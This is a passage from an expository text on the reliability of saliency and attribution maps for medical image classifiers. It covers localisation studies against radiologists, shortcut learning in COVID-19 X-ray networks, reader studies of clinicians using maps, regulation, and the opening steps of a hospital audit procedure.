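The argument that such disagreements are inevitable is weaker for images. Caraker and colleagues rank features by their average importance over a dataset, but a pixel position shows something different in every photograph. Their symmetry condition also fits convolutional networks less well than networks that treat their inputs as an unordered list, because swapping two neighbouring pixels does not generally turn one convolutional network into another. Mirroring the whole image does, apart from effects at the edges. If the photographs are as likely to face left as right, a network that relies more on the left side has an equally accurate mirrored version that relies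 more on the right.

The only images in their main test datasets were 64-pixel handwritten digits, and the models were again decision trees. About 28% of the pixel pairs were unstable.

More direct evidence comes from *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), which studies pools of 100 networks trained on two sets of small images. Each pool varied one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout. The study compared maps for pairs of networks that gave an image the same label, using plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Networks with similar accuracy could still differ in the features they appeared to use. The source of randomness made less difference for images than for tabular data, and a larger pool of near-optimal networks did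 not necessarily mean less agreement between their maps.

Attribution maps seem to depend more on the type of network than on the random seed. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained six types of network to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. Several predicted the ratings well. Their maps, from Grad-CAM, LIME and masking at several scales, were mostly stable across ten training runs of the same type of network but agreed only weakly between types. The comparison somewhat overstates the stability within each type, because the researchers retrained only a small final part of each network and kept the rest frozen.

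Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about the cues people use. The same caution applies to looking for new signs of a disease in one classifier's heat maps. If another accurate network highlights something else, both sets of maps may correctly describe their own networks without showing which sign matters more in the disease.

Comparing attributions over coarser regions may give more repeatable results. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into a grid and compares how different models rank the regions. Individual maps can vary with the training seed, but the correlations between these rankings stayed largely stable across seeds for both networks tested. The correlations are therefore better suited to comparing groups of models than to explaining a single prediction.

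## How well the maps locate disease in medical images

Developers of medical classifiers often show a heat map next to a prediction so that a doctor can see where the suspected disease is. Nobody has to outline the disease on thousands of training scans to produce these maps, because the network learns from labels such as "pneumonia". But the pixels that matter to the network may lie outside the disease, so researchers have compared the maps with regions that radiologists drew.

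### Overlap and hit rate

*Overlap* compares two areas. The researcher keeps only the pixels of the map above some threshold, which gives an area $A$, and compares it with the area $B$ inside the radiologist's outline:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B}$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that do not overlap. Its average over many images is the mIoU. *Hit rate* is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the radiologist's outline. It is the same score as in the pointing game, with the outline in place of a box.

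Suppose the outline is a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the map highlights a square of 20 by 20 around it. The overlap is $100/400 = 0.25$, but the map still scores a hit if its peak falls inside the outline. The same position error also lowers overlap more for small findings. If the map highlights a square of the right size but 5 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 0.90 for a square 100 pixels wide and 0.33 for one 10 pixels wide.

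### Seven methods against radiologists

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and Matthew Lungren led the most detailed comparison of the maps with radiologists, which appeared in October 2022 and is described in Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Their team used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and tested the maps on 668 X-rays from 500 other patients. They scored ten findings, including an enlarged heart and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

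Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings independently, and their agreement with the reference served as the human benchmark. A map could therefore match the benchmark without matching the reference perfectly.

The seven methods were Grad-CAM, two of its relatives (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. All seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination:

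| Grad-CAM compared with the radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten findings together | 24.0% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Lung lesions, the widest gap | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

The percentages are relative, so an overlap of 0.38 against a radiologist's 0.50 would count as 24% worse.

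The map overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did on atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), and on consolidation its score was more than twice theirs. That probably reflects how little the radiologists agreed with one another, since these findings have vague edges and the map did not beat them on hit rate. Even on the enlarged heart, where the radiologists agreed best, their overlap with the reference was only 0.720.

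A network can also recognise a finding well but map it poorly. For support devices, given two randomly chosen X-rays, one with a device and one without, the network ranked the one with the device higher 96.9% of the time. Its maps had an overlap of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9.

Integrated gradients highlights scattered pixels, which make a ragged outline, so the team first averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a square 100 pixels wide for DenseNet121 and 50 pixels wide for the other two networks. The overlap score therefore measures integrated gradients combined with this smoothing, whose width the team had tuned on other X-rays. The team considered the scatter harmless for hit rate because that uses a single pixel, but this is doubtful, since Kapishnikov and colleagues found single-pixel scores from integrated gradients unreliable.

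For occlusion, the team moved a 40-pixel window across the network's 320 by 320 input in steps of 40 pixels. This gives only 64 non-overlapping positions, so a small lesion on the border between two positions could easily get too low a score. A smaller step might have worked better.

All the maps were also averages over several saved versions of each network. Grad-CAM maps from the single best version had lower overlap than the averaged maps for all ten findings, so a hospital that runs only one version can expect somewhat worse maps than those behind the published scores.

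### Small and irregular findings

The team then looked at which findings the Grad-CAM maps missed. The expected overlap was 0.57 higher for the largest example of a finding than for the smallest. It was 0.43 lower for the most elongated shape than for the most compact, and 0.26 lower for the least rectangular shape than for the most rectangular.

Part of the size effect comes from how overlap is calculated, which would lower a radiologist's score too. But the gap between map and radiologist also widened for small and irregular findings, so the calculation cannot explain the whole effect. The team suspects that Grad-CAM's coarse resolution contributes. Its maps had 14 by 14 cells, stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square roughly 143 pixels on a side.

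Maps also overlapped better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. The team suggests that maps may be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. But some of this correlation comes from how the team calculated overlap. They blanked any map whose prediction fell below a set probability, so an unconfident prediction of a real finding got an overlap of zero.

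### Whether the model or the map is at fault

Suppose a network correctly reports a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and its map highlights the wrong part of the X-ray. Saporta's team points out that three explanations fit:

- The network relies on something other than the disease, and the map correctly shows this.
- The network relies on the disease, and the map is wrong.
- The network relies on something else, and the map is wrong about that as well.

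Overlap is poor in each case. The team calls the second case the nightmare because a user would reject a working network. They conclude that nobody should use these maps to judge whether a model relies on the right part of the image.

Doctors often insert a chest tube to drain the air around a collapsed lung, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to recognise the tube instead of the air. Most of the tube may lie outside the radiologist's outline, in which case a map that correctly highlighted the tube would get a poor score for overlap.

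Localisation scores therefore measure the network and the map together. They suit a product that displays the map to point at disease, since the doctor sees only the combined result, but they are the wrong measure for checking what the network has learned.

Covering the tube and running the classifier again, as in the earlier test of a text marker, can help to tell the explanations apart. If the probability hardly changes, the map is more likely to be at fault, although the same result could occur if other parts of the image contain the same evidence as the tube.

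### Maps against an average outline

A map can score well without depending on the patient's scan, because many diseases tend to appear in the same places. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) controlled for this by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation sets and using that one picture as the "map" for every patient.

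Researchers tested eight methods on two public sets of chest X-rays, one with outlined pneumothoraces (1,068 test images, 246 of them positive) and one with boxes around pneumonia (1,486 test images, 601 positive). They recorded each map's precision and recall at every threshold. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region, and recall is the share of that region that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect map. A random map scores about the share of the image that the region covers.

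| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the lowest of the eight | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the highest of the eight | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the region | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI was significantly better than the average outline, and even that advantage depends on the measure. When Arun and colleagues instead calculated how often a pixel inside the region outranked one outside it, XRAI scored 0.890 for pneumonia and the average box scored 0.886.

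The networks in the last row had an advantage because they were trained on the outlines, while the classifiers were trained only on a yes-or-no label for each X-ray. Given the gap, Arun and colleagues recommend training a detection or segmentation network when the user wants to know where the disease is. This requires a set of outlines for training, and the resulting network locates the disease but doesn't explain the classifier.

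They also tested whether the maps located disease better on a trained network than on one with random weights. For pneumonia, integrated gradients did not, but plain gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI did on the same network. This suggests that some of the network's evidence lay inside the boxes and that integrated gradients failed to show it, so at least part of the error here comes from the map.

The implementation may have contributed. Arun and colleagues used 25 steps, near the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient. A black baseline would also have assigned almost no attribution to the dark air in the pneumothorax images, whatever the network had learned.

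### Random weights and retrained networks

Arun and colleagues ran the weight randomisation test on the same X-rays, using structural similarity and signed maps. For a pass mark, they took the average similarity between the maps of randomly paired X-rays. A method passed if its maps for the trained and the fully randomised network were less alike than that. On the pneumothorax images:

| Method | Trained against random weights | Pass mark | Result |
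|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | Pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | Fail |

Integrated gradients failed even though its maps changed more than those of the two methods that passed. The pass mark depended on how similar a method's maps of different patients are to each other. Integrated gradients produces maps with little in common between patients, so they had to change more to pass than those of Guided Grad-CAM, which look alike from patient to patient. Grad-CAM passed by 0.005. The failure of XRAI is more convincing because its maps stayed very similar after the network had lost everything it had learned.

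Two further tests compared maps from separately trained networks. *Repeatability* used two networks of the same design, and *reproducibility* used two of different designs. The lower pass mark was a similarity of 0.5. XRAI had the highest repeatability on both sets of X-rays, at 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. But on the pneumothorax images, its maps for a trained network and a random network were more alike (0.814) than its maps for two trained networks. Much of its apparent consistency there probably comes from how it divides the X-ray into regions, which does not depend on the network.

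No method met every criterion, and integrated gradients failed all of them on both datasets. Its repeatability failures are the hardest to interpret, because retrained networks may use different evidence.

A map can also stay the same when it should change. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so slightly that experts struggled to identify the altered ones. The alterations lowered a commercial prototype's classification performance by 8.6% without affecting the map, so a user looking at the map would have had no warning.

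### Occlusion maps of lung scans

A map that points to the right place may still leave a radiologist unsure what the network has found there. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed occlusion maps to 36 radiologists. The maps came from a network that reads lung cancer screening scans. Half of the 20 cases were malignant, and the network had misclassified five of the 20.

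To make the maps, the team hid one cube of 4 by 4 by 4 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) at a time and recorded the change in the malignancy score. A scan of 128 voxels in each direction has 32,768 such cubes. The cubes are so small that hiding one may barely change the score for a large nodule. Small patches caused the same problem with the tennis ball.

The radiologists marked and described 41 distinct regions. Only 5 regions got the same main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", from everyone who described them. This figure overstates the disagreement, because a single dissenter ruled out unanimity. Overall agreement was 72% on correctly classified benign cases and 70% on correctly classified malignant ones. It was lower on the network's mistakes, at 66% and 50%, but with so few mistakes neither difference was statistically significant.

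The radiologists agreed almost perfectly on several highlighted blood vessels and an area of rib or diaphragm, all normal anatomy. The network may have relied on these areas, which would be a weakness, or the maps may have been misleading because hiding the areas only produced an odd-looking scan. The radiologists' descriptions are not enough to tell which is true, so Gandomkar and colleagues suggest matching highlighted areas with terms from radiology reports.

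The set-up may explain part of the disagreement. The radiologists saw only one slice of each scan, and a vessel cut crosswise can look like a nodule unless the reader scrolls through the neighbouring slices. They also knew the network's decision, which may have influenced their choice of words.

### Higher scores in 2026

Several recent papers report much better localisation. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images and found an average overlap of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91. *HybridCATNet* (2026), which combines a convolutional network with a transformer to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, reports an overlap of 0.812 for Grad-CAM.

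These scores are hard to compare with those from 2022, because each paper used its own images and outlines and looked for one disease instead of ten findings. An overlap of 0.812 would also exceed the 0.720 that radiologists reached with each other on the enlarged heart, which has a much clearer edge than pneumonia. Only a test on public outlines could show whether the method is that precise. The few lesions that the lung CT maps missed were mostly under 3 mm wide or low in contrast, so small findings are still harder to locate even where the average score is high.

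*MedicalPatchNet* (2026) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison because it reuses the radiologists' outlines from the 2022 study. It tests a self-explaining patch-based network alongside an ordinary one, EfficientNetV2-S. The two classified the ten findings almost equally well, scoring 0.907 and 0.908 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. The radiologists still had a substantially higher hit rate.

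The maps are better when the target is easier to locate. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* (Ozer, Guler and colleagues, 2026) looked for things that spoil a scan, such as buttons and clips on a chest X-ray. NormGrad, a method that combines gradients with the signals inside the network, had a hit rate of 0.863 on these objects. Its hit rate was 0.778 on heart MRI, where the target was a part of the heart that should not appear in the chosen view.

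Ozer and colleagues prefer hit rate to overlap because thresholding a map can produce an outline that misrepresents what the network used. They also consider hit rate closer to how radiologists direct their gaze. But a map that locates only one of five lesions still counts as a full hit, so hit rate should accompany a measure of extent wherever the number or size of lesions matters.

### Transformers on three-dimensional scans

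Vision transformers offer another kind of map, made from the attention weights with which the network combines information from different patches. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared such maps with Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network, a 3D ResNet. A radiologist judged 50 maps of each kind for each type of scan, without knowing which network had produced them:

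| | Right slice, ResNet | Right slice, transformer | Lesion core, ResNet | Lesion core, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lung CT | 14 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The improvement is large, but the transformer's maps still missed the core of the lesion in 93 of 150 cases. On the knee scans, the maps nearly always located the right slice but almost never located the cartilage tear, another small, elongated target.

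The comparison changes both the network and the type of map, so again either could explain the difference in localisation. The transformer was also the better classifier, most clearly on knee scans, where it scored 0.85 against the ResNet's 0.69. A network that often fails to recognise a tear is unlikely to produce a map that reliably locates one. Attention weights describe how the network mixes its inputs without measuring how much the output would change if those inputs changed, so they can locate a lesion well and still be poor attributions.

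Published scores have improved since 2022, and some of the gain from newer networks is probably real. Most of the gain is for Grad-CAM, its relatives and attention maps, so there is little new evidence that integrated gradients or occlusion locate disease better than before.

### Scans and slides without good outlines

Many pathology datasets label a whole slide or image without marking where the disease is. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* (2026) had no expert-marked regions to compare with its Grad-CAM maps, so it could not calculate their overlap. It treats the maps as a coarse guide for finding errors and warns against reading their edges as tumour boundaries.

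Without outlines of the disease, researchers can still test whether the highlighted pixels affect the classifier's output. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) blurred brain scans and chest X-rays, then restored the pixels each map ranked highest. XRAI and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, did well, but random masks sometimes beat established methods, so either the maps or the test may be unreliable.

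In retinal photographs, good localisation does not guarantee repeatable maps. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that integrated gradients located areas marked as diseased much better than an edge detector did. But *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) compared networks trained on different parts of a glaucoma dataset and found that their maps of the same photograph often had little in common. For two of the four network designs, the typical correlation was between 0 and 0.25.

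Where lesion outlines exist, a simple control is to compare the share of attribution inside a lesion with the share of the image that the lesion covers. If a tumour fills 5% of a scan and receives 20% of the attribution, it receives four times as much as it would in a uniform map. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) applied this control to 47 patients with brain lesions. The share of attribution inside the lesion tended to be higher for patients whose lesions the network outlined more accurately, with a correlation of 0.405. Lesion size could explain some of this correlation, since a large lesion is easier to outline and also captures more attribution by chance.

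## Using the maps to find shortcuts and support clinical decisions

A map that misses the disease can still be useful if it correctly shows what the classifier relied on. It may expose a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Developers and hospitals use maps this way to audit classifiers. A doctor may also see a map next to one patient's result. The two uses need different evidence because an auditor can examine hundreds of scans and run further tests, while the doctor has to decide about the patient with the map as it is.

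### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on text markers

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn.

The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from 112,120 images collected at a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the label. The team also built a second dataset from X-rays taken in one region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources but poorly on the other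 dataset, where those trained on the first lost half their predictive performance.

To see what the networks used, the team computed maps with expected gradients, using COVID-negative training images as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the image edges, the diaphragm and the heart's outline, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19.

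DeGrave and colleagues overstate their reason for choosing the method when they say that path methods provably mark important pixels and leave out unimportant ones. The axioms do not guarantee that a map predicts the effect of changing a pixel. The study's argument depends more on the steps that followed.

They trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. It altered the lungs, as one would hope, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label. They then edited X-rays by hand and recorded the change in the log-odds of COVID-19:

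| Edit | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Put the marker from a positive X-ray on a negative one | +13.85 |
| Put the marker from a negative X-ray on a positive one | −5.63 |
| Move the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners | +6.57 |

A rise of 13.85 in natural log-odds is enough to take a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. As a control, the team repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that at most four of the 1,000 had a larger effect than the real edit.

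These figures come from single X-rays or pairs, so they do not show the average effect. A random patch is also less conspicuous than white lettering, so a meaningless bright shape would have been a stricter control. But the poor results on the other dataset support the same conclusion.

However, testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. The team found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both datasets. If either of these is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier can use it and still perform well on the external test.

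### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had some idea of what to look for, because earlier research had found that pneumonia classifiers can use text on X-rays. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether maps also help someone who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut.

Researchers trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays or name dog breeds. In the training pictures of one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background as a cue. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of those pictures switched to the cue's class. In the normal networks used for comparison,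 fewer than 10% switched for any cue.

The structural similarity scores for integrated gradients with the hospital tag were:

| Comparison | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a network that relies on the tag, against the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Map of a normal network, against the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Maps of the two networks on pictures without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

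On the dog photographs, the maps matched the tag almost as well when the network did not rely on it as when it did. With plain gradients, the match was slightly better for the normal network, which did not rely on the tag (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network for a shortcut, not proof of one. With integrated gradients, part of the cause may be the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is large when a bright tag is compared with a black baseline and magnifies even a small gradient.

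The last row represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and looks only at ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this auditor would not notice the problem from the maps. The two networks' maps did differ, since a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak on their scale. But an auditor normally has no clean copy of the network for comparison, and a difference between maps does not reveal its cause. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods revealed it reliably even on pictures that contained it.

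*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. Even if a map contains the necessary information, someone has to notice it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely do not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend).

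| Median rating of a classifier with a shortcut | No warning about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The maps made people somewhat more doubtful of the classifier, but a rating of 3 does not mean they rejected it. TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user names in advance, led people to reject the classifier only when they had been told what to look for. The participants did not see integrated gradients maps, so it is unknown how they would have reacted to them.

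Some medical shortcuts are more like the blur than the tag, because they can affect the whole image and leave no particular spot for a map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes mammography networks that learned the look of one manufacturer's images and did worse on images from other equipment.

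One alternative is to test the dataset instead of the classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If a sharpness detector can tell COVID-19 scans from other scans, sharpness is available as a shortcut. The detectors revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals assembled. The method needs no heat maps, but it finds only the cues it has detectors for, and it cannot show whether a particular classifier uses them.

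### A map of one patient's retina

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye. They suggest that specialists could use the maps to build trust in the network, decide borderline grades and get ideas for further tests.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows one retinal photograph in which the attributions fall on a few visible lesions. The edges of the lesions have positive scores and the interiors negative ones, which the paper takes as a sign that the network focuses on the boundary. But a network that uses the whole lesion can produce the same pattern. Suppose the lesion is a dark spot and the network subtracts the brightness of the interior from that of the surroundings. If the interior has a brightness of 0.3 and the surroundings 0.8, then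 with a black baseline the interior scores −0.3 and the surroundings 0.8. A specialist who used the map to understand the network's reasoning could easily misread it.

### Grading retinopathy with and without maps

Two years later, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested whether such maps help doctors. Ten ophthalmologists used a five-level scale to grade 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. They worked without help, with the network's predicted grades, or with both those grades and an integrated gradients map. About 70% of the photographs showed no retinopathy, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019).

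For moderate or worse retinopathy, the average results were:

| | No help | Grades | Grades and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cases found) | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity (share of other patients correctly cleared) | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the grades. Out of 100 patients with moderate or worse disease, the doctors missed about 21 without help, 12 or 13 with the grades, and 11 with both the grades and the map. Out of 1,000 patients below that level, they wrongly flagged 34 without help, 39 with the grades, and 45 with both. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of help overlap widely, so the map's small additional effects on missed cases and false alarms are both uncertain.

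Compared with no help, seeing grades and maps together made doctors' exact grading more accurate for patients with retinopathy but less accurate for patients without it (P = 0.006). Any wrong grade for a healthy retina is an over-diagnosis, since the scale has nothing lower than "no retinopathy". One plausible reason for the drop is that a map always highlights something, even on a healthy retina, and a doctor may mistake a highlighted speck for a lesion.

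*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier abstract of the study, gives more detail, with nine readers and 1,804 photographs. For patients with disease, doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the network's grades, and 61.5% with maps added. The network alone was right 57.5% of the time. In most cases, maps gave no benefit beyond the grades. They helped when the photograph was poor, when the network was uncertain about an eye with some disease, and when there was a feature doctors often overlooked, such as scars from laser treatment.

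Both kinds of help made the doctors more confident but slower. They got faster during the experiment, most of all with the maps, so some of the delay probably came from unfamiliarity. No doctor saw a map without the grades, so the study cannot show the effect of the maps alone.

### Over-reliance in recent studies

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested categories that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came without heat maps, so the experiment shows how strongly a wrong answer can sway radiologists even without a map to make it more convincing.

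Marks on the image can have a similar effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the marks were false alarms, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. A misplaced hot spot on a heat map could plausibly mislead inexperienced readers in the same way.

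Explanations have not reliably protected doctors from bad predictions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop combines the effects of the biased predictions and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations caused harm. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians. They found that 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half trusted false AI diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

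*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations that pointed to features of the individual image improved radiologists' accuracy compared with explanations based on typical examples. They also made the radiologists more receptive to the system's advice, which helps only when the advice is right. Research by Gaube and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and experts hardly at all. Beginners were also the easiest to mislead in the mammography and aneurysm studies, so the clinicians who could benefit most from a map may also be the most at risk of being misled.

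Maps can also cause distrust. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists found the highlighted areas too broad and often in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave heat maps the lowest average score of the explanations they compared. One objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it’s confident".

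*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports the most encouraging recent result. Clinicians became faster and more accurate when given maps from a retinopathy network, even though the researchers chose the photographs so that the network was wrong on a quarter of them. This network produces its own evidence map and needs no separate attribution method, so the result does not show that integrated gradients or occlusion would help in the same way.

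### The argument over maps for single patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam oppose relying on explanations for decisions about individual patients. According to Innani and colleagues' summary, they argue that current methods often give false hope at this level. The evidence on heat maps supports this concern. A bright area over the lung shows where the network may have found something, but not whether it responded to fluid, a tube or the texture of the image. A doctor treating a patient cannot swap markers and retrain networks to find out, as DeGrave and colleagues could.

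On this view, trust in a device should come from testing, much as it does for a drug. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology took a similar position on AI tests for cancer. According to Innani and colleagues, the panel considered performance, sound reference data and success on new populations essential, but only recommended explainability. Innani and colleagues themselves think explanations are not always necessary but contribute to trust, especially in early use and high-stakes decisions.

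*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, presents maps as one useful check among several and compares them to cockpit instruments, which pilots use while keeping their limits in mind. If one method highlights a mass and another highlights the edge of the image, the review advises raising the discrepancy with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team. A radiologist who instead chose the map that fit their own impression would only confirm what they already believed.

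This is good advice for a department that oversees a tool, because strange maps from many patients can prompt an investigation. It is a weaker reason to show every doctor a map. The same review reports that 179 of 490 radiology studies of deep learning included explanations, but only one formally measured their quality. Increasing trust is also a doubtful benefit if doctors trust wrong predictions too.

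For a single patient, the case for showing a map is therefore weak unless a reader study has found a benefit for that task and that group of doctors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, suggests recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. A hospital can use these records to check for harm in use, because they show changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. Comparing cases with and without the map would show whether the map contributed to those changes.

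### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to give users enough information to interpret the output, understand its limits and oversee the system. The Act does not require heat maps, and Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) describe it as technology-neutral in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*. A map may help developers meet the information requirement, but a misleading one could hinder them.

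These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. The review adds that the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover medical devices, and that EU data protection law gives no general right to a technical explanation.

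The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a device. US law exempts some decision-support software, but not image analysis, however well its output is explained. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency. They advise developers to communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data and, where appropriate, how the model works. The principles do not require pixel maps for approval. Including a heat map is therefore the company's choice, and it is reasonable to ask what evidence supports it.

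### An audit in five steps

Suppose a hospital wants to check a network that detects arthritis on knee X-rays, some of which carry a clinic's tag.

1. State the question and what would count as a failure, such as the tag raising the predicted probability of arthritis by 0.05 or more. Staff who take the X-rays can suggest other cues by explaining how clinics differ in equipment and routine. Maps can add to this list but should not shorten it.

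2. Fix the settings before looking at any results. The checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose covers most of them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found in a breast MRI study that the ranking of explanation methods depended strongly on how the test was set up, so anyone who chooses the settings afterwards can pick a flattering result. Following the advice of Adebayo and colleagues, compute the maps on X-rays that contain the tag and for the class that the tag would support.

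3. Test the maps on a planted marker. Train one network with a marker only on arthritic knees and another with the marker on half the X-rays of each class. Add the marker to new X-rays to confirm that only the first network responds to it. A useful method highlights the marker for that network and not for the other. Then toss a coin to choose which network supplies each of 20 maps, and ask a colleague to identify the source. Guesswork gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Repeat the test with a slight blur over the whole image, since a method that finds a tag may miss a cue with no location.

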